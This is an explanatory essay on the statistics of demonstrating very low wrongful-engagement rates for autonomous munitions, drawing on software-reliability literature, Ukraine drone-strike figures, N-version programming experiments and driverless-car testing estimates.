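The war in Ukraine shows roughly how many attacks a modern army can make. Ukraine recorded 819,737 drone hits with video confirmation in 2025, according to Dnes.bg. It recorded more than two million from January to 17 November 2026, according to UA.NEWS's *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026), and the monthly count rose from about 105,800 in January to about 257,264 in October. At October's rate, Ukraine would record 100,000 hits in about 12 days. These are one side's wartime figures, though the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) says that Brave1, a defence innovation cluster, verifies each recorded hit.

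Russia's exposure is also large. It used more than 100,000 drones against Ukraine in 2025, according to Ukrainian government figures in UNN's *How long did the air raid alert last*. The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, is closer to the invented example than most of these drones. *Ukraine’s air defence forces destroyed over 5,300 aerial targets and 48,000 drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine's air force claimed to have destroyed 707 Lancets in July 2026, which excludes any that got through.

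The choice of unit also makes a large difference here. In July 2026, Ukraine's unmanned units carried out 449,000 missions and hit 226,000 targets (*AFU unmanned systems units carried out over 449,000 missions in July*, 2026). One branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, reported 230,843 missions, including 128,000 strike missions, and 53,755 different targets hit (*USF birds hit over 53 thousand targets in July*, 2026). If ten of that branch's attacks had been wrongful (an invented number), the rate would have been about one in 23,000 missions, one in 12,800 strike missions or one in 5,400 targets.

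None of these figures is a count of engagement decisions, which would have to include every car, tractor and person that a weapon assessed and left alone. The closest published figure may be in the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*, which describes a Ukrainian database of more than six million object detections, but the examples it lists are tanks, artillery and other military objects. The hit counts are also a poor record of failures, because drone crews submit videos to earn points that they can spend on equipment, and they have little reason to submit a video of a mistake.

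Very few of these attacks, and perhaps none, are known to have been autonomous engagements. The Decoder, citing a CSIS report, wrote in April 2026 that systems able to find, select and engage targets on their own did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. It added that Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024 and produced about two million drones in all that year. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, also described the drones on both sides as semi-autonomous, but thought that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous ones could plausibly be operating on a battlefield within a few years. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but reports of its statement give no absolute number. The ministry also said that a human decides when to use the weapon.

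The true number may not be zero. An expert told UNN that AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukraine's drone units show in their videos. Some of those strikes might count as autonomous, depending on what the operator had already chosen. If autonomous weapons had made even 1% of October's hits, they would have made about 2,600 attacks that month, and at that pace they would take more than three years to reach 100,000.

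## Calculating what failure-free tests show

Once testers have defined a trial and a failure, they can calculate what a failure-free record shows. A munition that fails each trial with probability *p* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 5%, it would get through 20 trials about 36% of the time, so a failure-free record would be no surprise. With a *p* of 30%, it would do so less than once in 1,000 attempts, so 20 trials without a failure would be strong evidence that *p* is below 30%.

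The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of no failures in *n* tests drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an exact bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Taking logarithms of the equation gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. Since ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*, which is the rule of three.

The rule comes from medical statistics. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, trace it to a 1981 article by Louis and a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 trials, though even at 20 trials it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems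 Comments and Replies*, prefers 3/(*n* + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact limit from three trials upwards. At 300 trials the plain rule gives 1% and the exact formula 0.994%, a difference that matters less than the other problems an assessor faces.

Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons who reported no serious complications. They used published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

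### How many trials a requirement takes

The exact formula also works in the other direction, giving the number of clean trials needed to support a required rate.

| Required limit on *p* | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,302,584 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Demonstrating a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials, but going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 54% more. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multipliers for safety software, rounded to 3 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

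At ten live trials a day, 2,995,731 trials would take about 820 years. Finishing within a year would require more than 8,200 trials a day.

The hypothetical munition's 300 failure-free live trials are one more than the table requires for a failure rate of one in 100. The results best fit a munition that never fails, but at 95% confidence they cannot rule out as many as about 990 wrongful attacks in the planned campaign. They give almost no support to the claimed rate of one in a million. A munition with a failure rate just above that would pass all 300 trials 99.97% of the time, so the trials support the claim at a confidence level of only 0.03%.

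If each of the manufacturer's 10 million simulated trials were as informative as a live trial, they would put the limit at about 0.3 in a million, well within the claim.

### Allowing failures and rejecting good systems

A reliability demonstration test fixes the number of trials and the number of permitted failures in advance. Permitting no failures keeps the test as short as possible, but munitions that meet the requirement will often fail it. A munition with a true failure rate of one in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995,731 trials without a failure. A munition with half that failure rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a munition needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the one the test is meant to demonstrate.

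A test can accept a bad system or reject a good one, and standard military test plans state the risk of each. A 95% confidence level controls only the first risk. Allowing some failures reduces the second but requires a longer test, because the upper limit rises from about 3/*n* with no failures to 4.74/*n* with one, 6.30/*n* with two and 7.75/*n* with three.

| Failures permitted | Trials needed to show one in a million at 95% | Failure rate that passes 90% of the time |
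|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million | 1 in 28 million |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 1 in 5.7 million |
| 3 | 7.75 million | 1 in 4.4 million |

A developer able to run 7.75 million trials would probably prefer the last test, because a munition four times better than required is easier to build than one 28 times better. All four tests protect the buyer equally, but officials might still find it awkward to approve a weapon that wrongly attacked something three times in testing.

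The same multipliers apply to records from real use. Patriot made two wrongful attacks in roughly 2.46 million possible sightings of friendly aircraft, which would give an upper limit of about 2.6 wrongful attacks per million possible sightings if one could treat the sightings as independent.

The parties must choose how many failures to permit before the test begins. Suppose a manufacturer plans to permit none, sees one, and extends the test to 4.74 million trials as if it had planned to permit one. A munition exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the manufacturer also extended the test after a second failure, it would pass 9.4% of the time.

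Choosing the kind of failure after seeing the results causes a similar problem. A manufacturer whose munition struck some tractors might point out that it never struck a bus or an ambulance, and quote a limit of 3/*n* for each. But if testers recorded 20 kinds of object, the munition may well have missed some of them by luck. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives a simple, cautious limit that covers every unseen kind at once. With *M* kinds at 95% confidence, it is ln(*M*/0.05)/*n*, or about 6/*n* for 20 kinds, which is twice the manufacturer's figure.

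Adding separate limits together can also make a weapon look worse than the evidence warrants, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose testers run 300 trials of the munition's recognition software and another 300 of its ability to stay inside its area, all without a failure. The 95% limit on the sum of the two failure rates is about 1%, the same as the limit on each rate alone. Adding the two limits would give 2%, which is too high because if both rates were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 0.25%, far below the 5% that the confidence level allows.

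### The chance of a clean campaign

A commander may care less about *p* than about whether the next campaign will pass without a wrongful engagement. Estimating that chance requires a prior belief about *p*. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the trials. Averaged over those values, the chance of *k* successes in a row is 1/(*k* + 1). After *n* successes, the chance that the next *m* trials also succeed is therefore 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) divided by 1/(*n* + 1), or (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

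After 300 failure-free trials, the hypothetical munition would have a 99.7% chance of completing the next trial without failure and about a 50% chance of completing the next 300 without failure. Its chance of making all 100,000 decisions in the campaign without failure would be 0.3%. After three million failure-free trials, that chance would be 96.8%.

With the same prior, *p* has a 95% probability of lying below about 3/(*n* + 1), almost exactly the rule of three. Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a chance of more than 19 in 20 that the requirement holds, which would be about right with this prior. But the uniform prior is hard to defend, because it gives a probability of one half to values of *p* above 50%, and no one would take a munition to a test range if it attacked wrongly more often than not.

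Other priors that look equally neutral give very different results, as Winkler and colleagues show with a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye's risk. Winkler and colleagues could bring this limit as close to zero as they liked by switching between priors that statisticians have proposed as uninformative. A prior based on experience with the old dye gave a limit of 0.11%.

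The biologist J. B. S. Haldane allowed for the possibility that a rule has no exceptions. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), the chance of an exception on the next trial then falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of successes. If half the prior probability goes to a perfect munition and the rest is spread uniformly, the chance of a failure after 300 clean trials is about one in 91,000, compared with one in 302 under the uniform prior. The chance of a clean campaign rises from 0.3% to 99.7%. Both calculations use the same 300 trials, so almost all of the difference comes from the prior belief that the munition might be perfect. Few people would believe that of software that has to distinguish tanks from tractors.

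Winkler and colleagues conclude that assessors should be candid about what they know rather than aim to be conservative. They draw on a newborn screening programme in which Smith's daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Estimating the false-positive rate with the rule of three gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, whereas a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%. The pessimistic assumption about the test therefore produced the lower estimate of her risk. The argument is persuasive where, as with the dye, a similar product has a long record. For a new weapon, an assessor may be able to defend only part of a prior, and conservative Bayesian inference gives the worst result consistent with that part.

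### Trials that resemble each other

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and that each has the same failure probability. Simulated trials are often not independent, because engineers build one scene and run it many times with small changes.

Suppose a simulator runs three million trials as 3,000 scenes of 1,000 trials each. In most scenes the invented munition never fails, but in a few bad ones, perhaps with low sun and farm machinery, it strikes wrongly in a tenth of trials. A thousand trials would almost certainly expose a bad scene, so a run without failures means that none of the 3,000 scenes was bad. The rule of three then puts the share of bad scenes below one in 1,000. Because the munition fails in a tenth of the trials in a bad scene, *p* could be as high as one in 10,000, the same limit that 30,000 independent trials without a failure would give.

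When trials come in groups of size *k*, with a correlation of *r* between trials in the same group, statisticians count *n* trials as about *n*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. In this example *r* is about 0.1, and the formula gives 29,732. The formula is only a rough guide, because groups with the same correlation can behave differently. If one group in ten shared a single outcome across all its trials and the rest behaved independently, *r* would also be 0.1, but the record would be equivalent to about 2.7 million independent trials. An assessor therefore needs to know how the developers generated the scenes as well as how many trials they ran.

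Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop the assumption that trials are independent. Besides *p*, their model has a second parameter, which is the probability that a failure on one trial is followed by a failure on the next. If this parameter equals *p*, the trials are independent. If it is 1, every trial has the same result as the first, so a system passes any number of trials with probability 1 − *p*. A system whose *p* is slightly above 1 in 10,000 could then pass them all with a probability of nearly 0.9999.

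The assessor only has to give some probability to the trials being positively correlated, without believing that every trial repeats the first. Salako and Zhao then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As clean trials accumulate, this confidence rises, reaches a peak and eventually falls towards zero. It falls because a longer clean run is less probable if the trials are independent and the system has a fixed failure rate, even a low one, but just as probable as a shorter one if every trial repeats the first.

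Even a small doubt about whether trials are independent can greatly raise the upper limit on the failure rate. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider a system that cannot be completely free of faults but has completed 100,000 trials without failure. If the assessor is certain that the trials are independent, the upper limit at 99% confidence is 4.7 failures in 100,000 trials. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to the trials being positively correlated, the limit rises to one failure in ten trials, more than 2,000 times higher.

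This worst case of perfect correlation seems far-fetched for a munition that meets thousands of different scenes, but less so for the test itself. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may all be easy, or that the procedure for detecting failures may not work. Either fault could prevent any failures from being recorded, however long the test ran. It makes more sense to look for evidence against those explanations than to run more of the same trials. A few isolated failures can help, because they show that the trials are not all repeats of the first and that the detection procedure can catch at least some failures.

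Salako and Zhao find that confidence does not collapse if the system might be free of faults. They think a simple reactor protection system could be fault-free, but not a self-driving car, which relies on machine learning. A munition that uses machine learning to recognise its targets is more like the car in this respect.

### Memory between trials

The failure probability must also stay constant from one trial to the next. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, doubt that most software meets this condition. They describe a program with a counter that returns to zero on the 65,536th run and causes an error. After 65,535 clean runs, the rule of three would put the failure probability below about one in 22,000, even though the next run would be certain to fail. They add that running a million copies of a program for an hour each provides little evidence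 about whether one copy will run for two hours.

Ladkin and Littlewood accept that most programs store information between inputs, so they treat everything from one restart to the next as a single trial. For the invented munition, a trial would be a whole flight from power-up, with an hour of search and five engagement decisions. Since a munition can strike only once, 600,000 failure-free flights support the same limit of one wrongful engagement per million decisions as three million separate decisions would. Testing whole flights also covers faults that appear only after 50 minutes in the air, which a simulator running isolated scenes would miss. The manufacturer's 10 million simulated trials would count as flights only if the manufacturer had run each one as a whole flight from power-up.

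### Failures that nobody recorded

Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection of failures. If testers detect only a share *d* of failures, the chance of recording one on any trial falls from *p* to *dp*, and the upper limit becomes 3/(*dn*). For the 300 live trials, a detection rate of 50% would double the limit to about 2%. In a simulator, a program usually does the scoring. If its scoring rule missed nine in ten wrongful engagements, 10 million trials with no recorded failures would give the same upper limit as one million with perfect detection.

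Testers can't estimate *d* from a clean record, but they can measure it by slipping staged failures into the recordings, such as 60 strikes on the wrong vehicle, and counting how many the scorers catch. If the scorers catch all 60, the rule of three puts the share they miss below about 5%, provided the staged failures are as hard to spot as real ones.

### Conditions that the trials left out

Even when every result is scored correctly, a test covers only the conditions included in it. If a share *q* of future engagement decisions takes place in conditions the trials left out, the munition could fail every time in those conditions, which raises the upper limit on its failure rate by up to *q*. If *q* is 0.1%, the untested conditions alone could still produce about 100 wrongful attacks in the campaign, even after three million failure-free trials. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million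 therefore requires *q* to be below one in a million too. Showing this from observation would take about three million recorded decisions from real use, none of them in conditions missing from the trials.

Testing too little in one condition has a similar effect. Suppose only 30,000 of three million failure-free trials took place over farmland, but farmland makes up half of the campaign. Those trials show only that the failure probability over farmland is below one in 10,000, so the limit for the whole campaign is one in 20,000, or 50 times the claimed rate.

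Ladkin and Littlewood insist that inputs in future use must follow exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. Their example is a program with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The test records may not include that combination, and the program will fail whenever that combination occurs in service. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Armies at war routinely use such jammers, so a munition tested without one would have a large *q*.

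An enemy can also change the conditions after the test. Suppose the invented munition always mistakes one unusual arrangement of vehicles for a missile launcher, and the arrangement occurs once in 10 million decisions. The munition has a 74% chance of passing a test of three million trials. If the enemy discovers the fault and sets up that arrangement for one decision in 1,000, the campaign will produce about 100 wrongful attacks. The test result was correct for the test conditions, but the enemy has made *p* 10,000 times higher. If the enemy can use a decoy at will, the failure rate against it has to be calculated only from the trials that included it. If 300 of the three million failure-free trials did, the upper limit on that rate is about 1%.

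### Repaired failures left out of the count

Manufacturers often repair faults during testing and then report that no known failures remain. Daniels and Tudor object that a program that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and was repaired each time differs from one that ran for 10,000 hours without failure. Neither has a known fault at the end, but they would expect the repaired program to go on failing in new ways. Ten failures give a multiplier of about 17, so if the repairs had achieved nothing, the upper limit would be about 17 failures per 10,000 hours, rather than the three that a failure-free record would support.

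If the invented munition had struck a bus on its 150th live trial and the manufacturer had repaired the software before the remaining 150, the record would not support a limit of 1%. An assessor who assumed only that the repair did not make the software less reliable would count one failure in 300 trials, which gives a limit of about 1.6%. An assessor who treated the repaired software as new would count only the 150 failure-free trials after the repair, which gives a limit of about 2%.

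## Why testing alone cannot reach very low failure rates in software

A manufacturer facing three million failure-free trials will look for shortcuts. The maker of the hypothetical munition might repair each fault it finds and extrapolate the improvement, point to its record with earlier weapons, or install three separately written recognition programs and let them vote. Two papers from 1993 examined these shortcuts for critical software, such as that in aircraft, and found that none saves enough testing. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reason mainly from prior beliefs. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, use classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

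Both papers mainly concern failure rates far lower than the munition's. Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. At five engagement decisions an hour, the invented claim allows one wrongful engagement in 200,000 hours, which they would class as moderate reliability. So their conclusion that nobody can measure ultrareliability doesn't automatically apply to the munition, although several of their arguments do.

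### How little a clean test adds to an earlier belief

If software has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior opinion of its reliability should give it even odds of running that long again without failing, as in the earlier calculation for 300 trials. Littlewood and Strigini point out that giving it even odds of lasting a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free running, or about 114,000 years.

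An observer who already believes a program is reliable can reach a stronger conclusion after testing it, but mostly because of that prior belief. Suppose the program must have a 50% chance of lasting a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failure. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the test raises the observer's estimate of that chance to 50% only if the estimate was already 45.8%.

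The gain is so small because, by Bayes' rule, passing a test can at most divide the observer's earlier belief by the probability they gave the program of passing. Here that probability was about 92%, and 45.8% divided by 0.92 is about 50%. Suppose the buyer of the invented munition thought it 95% likely to pass all 300 live trials and gave the one-in-a-million claim a 10% chance of being true. A clean record would raise that 10% to at most 10.5%.

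A test is more informative to someone who expects the program either to fail early or to last a very long time. If an observer gives it a 50% chance of failing in the first 1,000 hours and a 25% chance of lasting a million, then 1,000 hours without a failure raises the chance of its lasting a million from 25% to 50%. That belief might suit a munition with a badly fitted sensor, which would go wrong almost at once, but it doesn't suit faults with rare triggers, such as a harvester seen in low sun.

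### Why the last faults take so long to find

Reliability growth models fit a curve to the times between failures as engineers repair each fault, then extrapolate the curve. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054 units. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. The estimated mean time to failure grew roughly as the square root of the running time, so if the pattern continued, a tenfold improvement would take about 100 times as much testing.

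Testing alone cannot reach very low failure rates, probably because software faults differ greatly in how often they are triggered. Faults triggered often show up first, and engineers remove them. Each remaining fault takes longer to appear, and removing it reduces the failure rate less.

Edward Adams of IBM analysed faults that customers reported between 1975 and 1980 and found that some are triggered very rarely. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Suppose a program's only remaining faults are 100 of this kind. Together they would cause a failure about every 50 years, or 438,000 hours, which is too often to meet a target of one failure in a million hours. Testers would wait 50 years on average for the next failure, and repairing the fault behind it would lower the failure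 rate by only 1%.

Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, describes the same data differently, saying that a third of the customers' reports concerned such rare faults. He concludes that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of a program's failures. That would not follow if the figure is a third of all faults, because very rare faults could make up a third of the total and still cause far fewer than a third of the failures. The argument about late testing holds whether the third refers to reports or to faults.

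Butler and Finelli extrapolated growth curves for six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, it would take 23 repairs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

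These figures are optimistic because they assume that the trend holds far beyond the observed data and that every repair works. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

### Good developers and well-tested parts

A manufacturer may have used the same development method on many projects, all of them successful. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past project as a trial. With a uniform prior, ten successes in ten projects give the next one a 91.7% chance of success. But "success" means that the product met its ultra-high reliability requirement, and few developers could show that for even one product. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

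A failure-free test adds modestly to the confidence that a good record provides. Suppose an assessor starts out 91.7% confident that a product meets the requirement, and thinks that a product that missed it would still pass the test nine times in ten. A pass raises that confidence to 92.4%.

Another approach is to test the parts separately and calculate the reliability of the whole. This works well for components that wear out, since engineers know how often they fail and how those failures combine. But the model of how the parts fit together usually comes from the design, so it tends to leave out the design's mistakes. Mathematical proofs have a similar weakness because they apply only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. Even if engineers proved that the hypothetical munition never attacks outside its stored boundary, it could still hit a village because someone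 entered the wrong coordinates.

### Three programs and a vote

Engineers have long protected hardware by installing three copies of a part and using the output that most of them agree on. Three copies of one program would all contain the same bugs, so in N-version programming, separate teams write different programs to the same specification.

Butler and Finelli show why a system in which three programs vote is attractive. Suppose each program fails once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the voting system would fail about once in 93 million hours. If the programs don't fail independently, the system's chance of failing in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

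*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

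The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For instance, more than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, and forgot that the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees.

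Students wrote the experiment's programs, which all addressed one problem and were at most about 1,000 lines long, and Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalise from the results. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

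Programs can be expected to share failures because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that suggests the next will have trouble with it too. For example, a tractor under a tarpaulin at dusk would probably be hard for all three of a munition's recognition programs.

AI coding agents have since made extra versions easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 agent-written programs in three languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language made almost no difference. Shape of Code's counts for each language imply that in at least 416 of those 429 cases, two or more programs failed in each language.

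Voting still made the programs about three times as reliable. Ron and colleagues found an average of 387 failures per million cases for single programs and 131 for groups of three that voted. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been about 0.3, an improvement of more than a thousandfold.

Experiments can disprove that a particular set of programs fails independently when failures are fairly common, but they can't establish independence for systems that almost never fail. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure. If they took this as proof of independence, they would calculate a rate of three failures in 10 billion hours, which is over 300 times too low.

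### What faster computers changed

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They still thought that there are limits to what anyone can credibly claim about a system before it enters service, and that some requirements far exceed those limits. But cheap, fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now whether the test equipment reproduced real operating conditions faithfully and whether the program that judged the results could be trusted.

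They also corrected a common misreading of their work, that it set a fixed limit on what testing can show, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had only shown how much testing each claim needs and left readers to judge whether that much testing was practical. They were disappointed that engineers had collected so little evidence about their own methods, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

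Butler and Finelli accounted for fast testing in 1993. A flight control system that receives ten inputs a second would need about 1.14 million years of testing to reach their standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli doubted that many slow systems could be run that quickly, and their paper was about real-time systems. The hypothetical munition makes five decisions an hour, so it also counts as slow. If each simulated decision took a tenth of a second, three million would take three and a half days.

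In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues for using the speed at which software can be tested. His team at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government body, tested a control algorithm that was already in service. They ran 320 test cases a second on a single processor core, and checking the answers took most of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence requires 4.6 million tests without a failure, which would take four hours at that speed. For some small programs, engineers can test every possible input.

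Ashmore thinks an estimated failure rate is worth having even if it is only right to within a factor of ten. In his example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third component has no backup and fails once in 100,000 uses. Engineers sometimes enter an absurdly low failure rate for the software, which makes the third component look like the main danger. But if the program and the mechanical part each fail once in 100 uses, they will fail together once in 10,000, ten times as often as the third component, so engineers should work on that pair first.

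He says his argument holds only if the requirements are right, the test inputs match those in real use, and a program can check the answers. For real-time software whose reliability is measured per hour, he estimates that testing would take 4.61 million hours, which he thinks is barely plausible.

The munition's recognition software is much harder to test than a control algorithm. Even a picture of 100 by 100 black or white dots has 2^10,000 possible versions, so nobody can test them all. Nobody can write a formal definition of a tank to check each answer against, either. A simulator can check answers about its own scenes because it records which objects it drew, but the result then depends on how well the scenes match the real world.

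The technology of 1993 therefore explains many of the very long test durations, but not the number of trials required. That number follows from arithmetic, as does the small gain from a test that everyone expected the system to pass. The claim that late repairs improve reliability slowly rests on an observation about how faults vary, which Adams's data support. The durations also depend on how many copies testers can run at once. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten. By their calculation, 10,000 copies would cut a test of 1.14 million years to 114 years.

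### What driverless cars can show

Cars are a good test of that last point, because companies can run thousands of them. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing a rate no higher than that, at 95% confidence, takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the same rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

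*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports similar estimates from industry. Volvo estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 50% improvement on human drivers, and Mobileye estimated 30 billion miles to show a 99.9% improvement. The paper criticises all of these models for using a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with up to ten fatal crashes.

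Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so demonstrating their rates takes far fewer test miles. The table applies the formula for failure-free trials, and its equivalent for ten failures, to the rates for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock use.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no events | Miles needed with ten events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 1.6 billion |
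| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 22 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 8.9 million |

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes. That was enough to suggest that they had fewer minor crashes than human drivers, but not to compare injuries or deaths. A later fleet that had driven 100 million miles could have about 60 injuries and still demonstrate an injury rate below that of human drivers. But even with no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. The comparison is also fair only if the fleet and the human drivers face similar conditions. A taxi service that avoids motorways and snow should be compared with human drivers on the same streets and in the same weather.

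In December 2025, Derek Jones, who writes the *Shape of Code* blog, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers and asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND had asked whether testing could justify putting a new vehicle on the road in large numbers, whereas Jones considered a fleet already in use. Regulators can see afterwards that most types of airliner have been safe, but it is hard to tell beforehand whether a new type will be one of the few that kill many people before engineers correct the design. Jones is right that a large fleet can quickly show whether a design is safe, but by then the public has already borne the risk.

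### What a munition lacks

A driverless taxi earns money and adds to the evidence about its reliability with every mile it carries a passenger, but a live strike usually destroys the munition.

Early driverless cars also had trained drivers ready to take over, which kept the risk tolerable while the software was still poor. Engineers could afterwards work out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. An operator can take over a munition only while the radio link works, and an enemy will try to jam it.

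Strigini suggests in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that companies can also expand in steps. If a company has 90% prior confidence that its cars are much safer than required, one clean vehicle-year can justify five more, and those six can justify another 30. At the same ratio, 300 clean trials of the invented munition would justify 1,500 further decisions, then 9,000, then 54,000, and the next step would cover the whole campaign. But the army would need grounds for the 90% confidence, and after each step it would need a reliable way to find out whether the munition had attacked anything wrongly.

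Failures of autonomous weapons in the field are harder to find out about than car crashes. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, although Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported. A munition may strike behind enemy lines and destroy its own recordings, and the only witnesses may be people the army will not believe.

The task also changes faster in war. Strigini accepts that even for cars it is normally wrong to assume that nothing changes, since manufacturers update their software and traffic evolves. But few people on the road are trying to make a car crash, whereas an enemy works hard to ensure that munitions are wasted. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones. The sophisticated technology needed to protect against the enemy is at odds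 with the simple, conservative designs needed to protect against the system's own faults.

An army could copy part of the car makers' method by flying the munition without a warhead over farms and towns at home and recording what it would have attacked. At five decisions an hour, three million decisions would take 600,000 flying hours. A thousand reusable airframes flying eight hours a day could finish in 75 days. The flights would be expensive, but they would safely test the munition on real tractors, buses and harvesters. They would not test it against enemy jamming or decoys.

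### Whether to give up numerical claims

Some engineers, including Ladkin, would stop claiming very low failure rates for software. Ladkin points out that good developers leave up to one fault per 1,000 lines of code, and that the best he knew of had left about one per 25,000. At those rates, he argues, nobody can be confident before testing that a large program fails less than once in a million hours, and testing cannot provide that confidence. He favours developing software by rigorous mathematical methods and measuring the results, but he doesn't think this can support ultra-low claims either.

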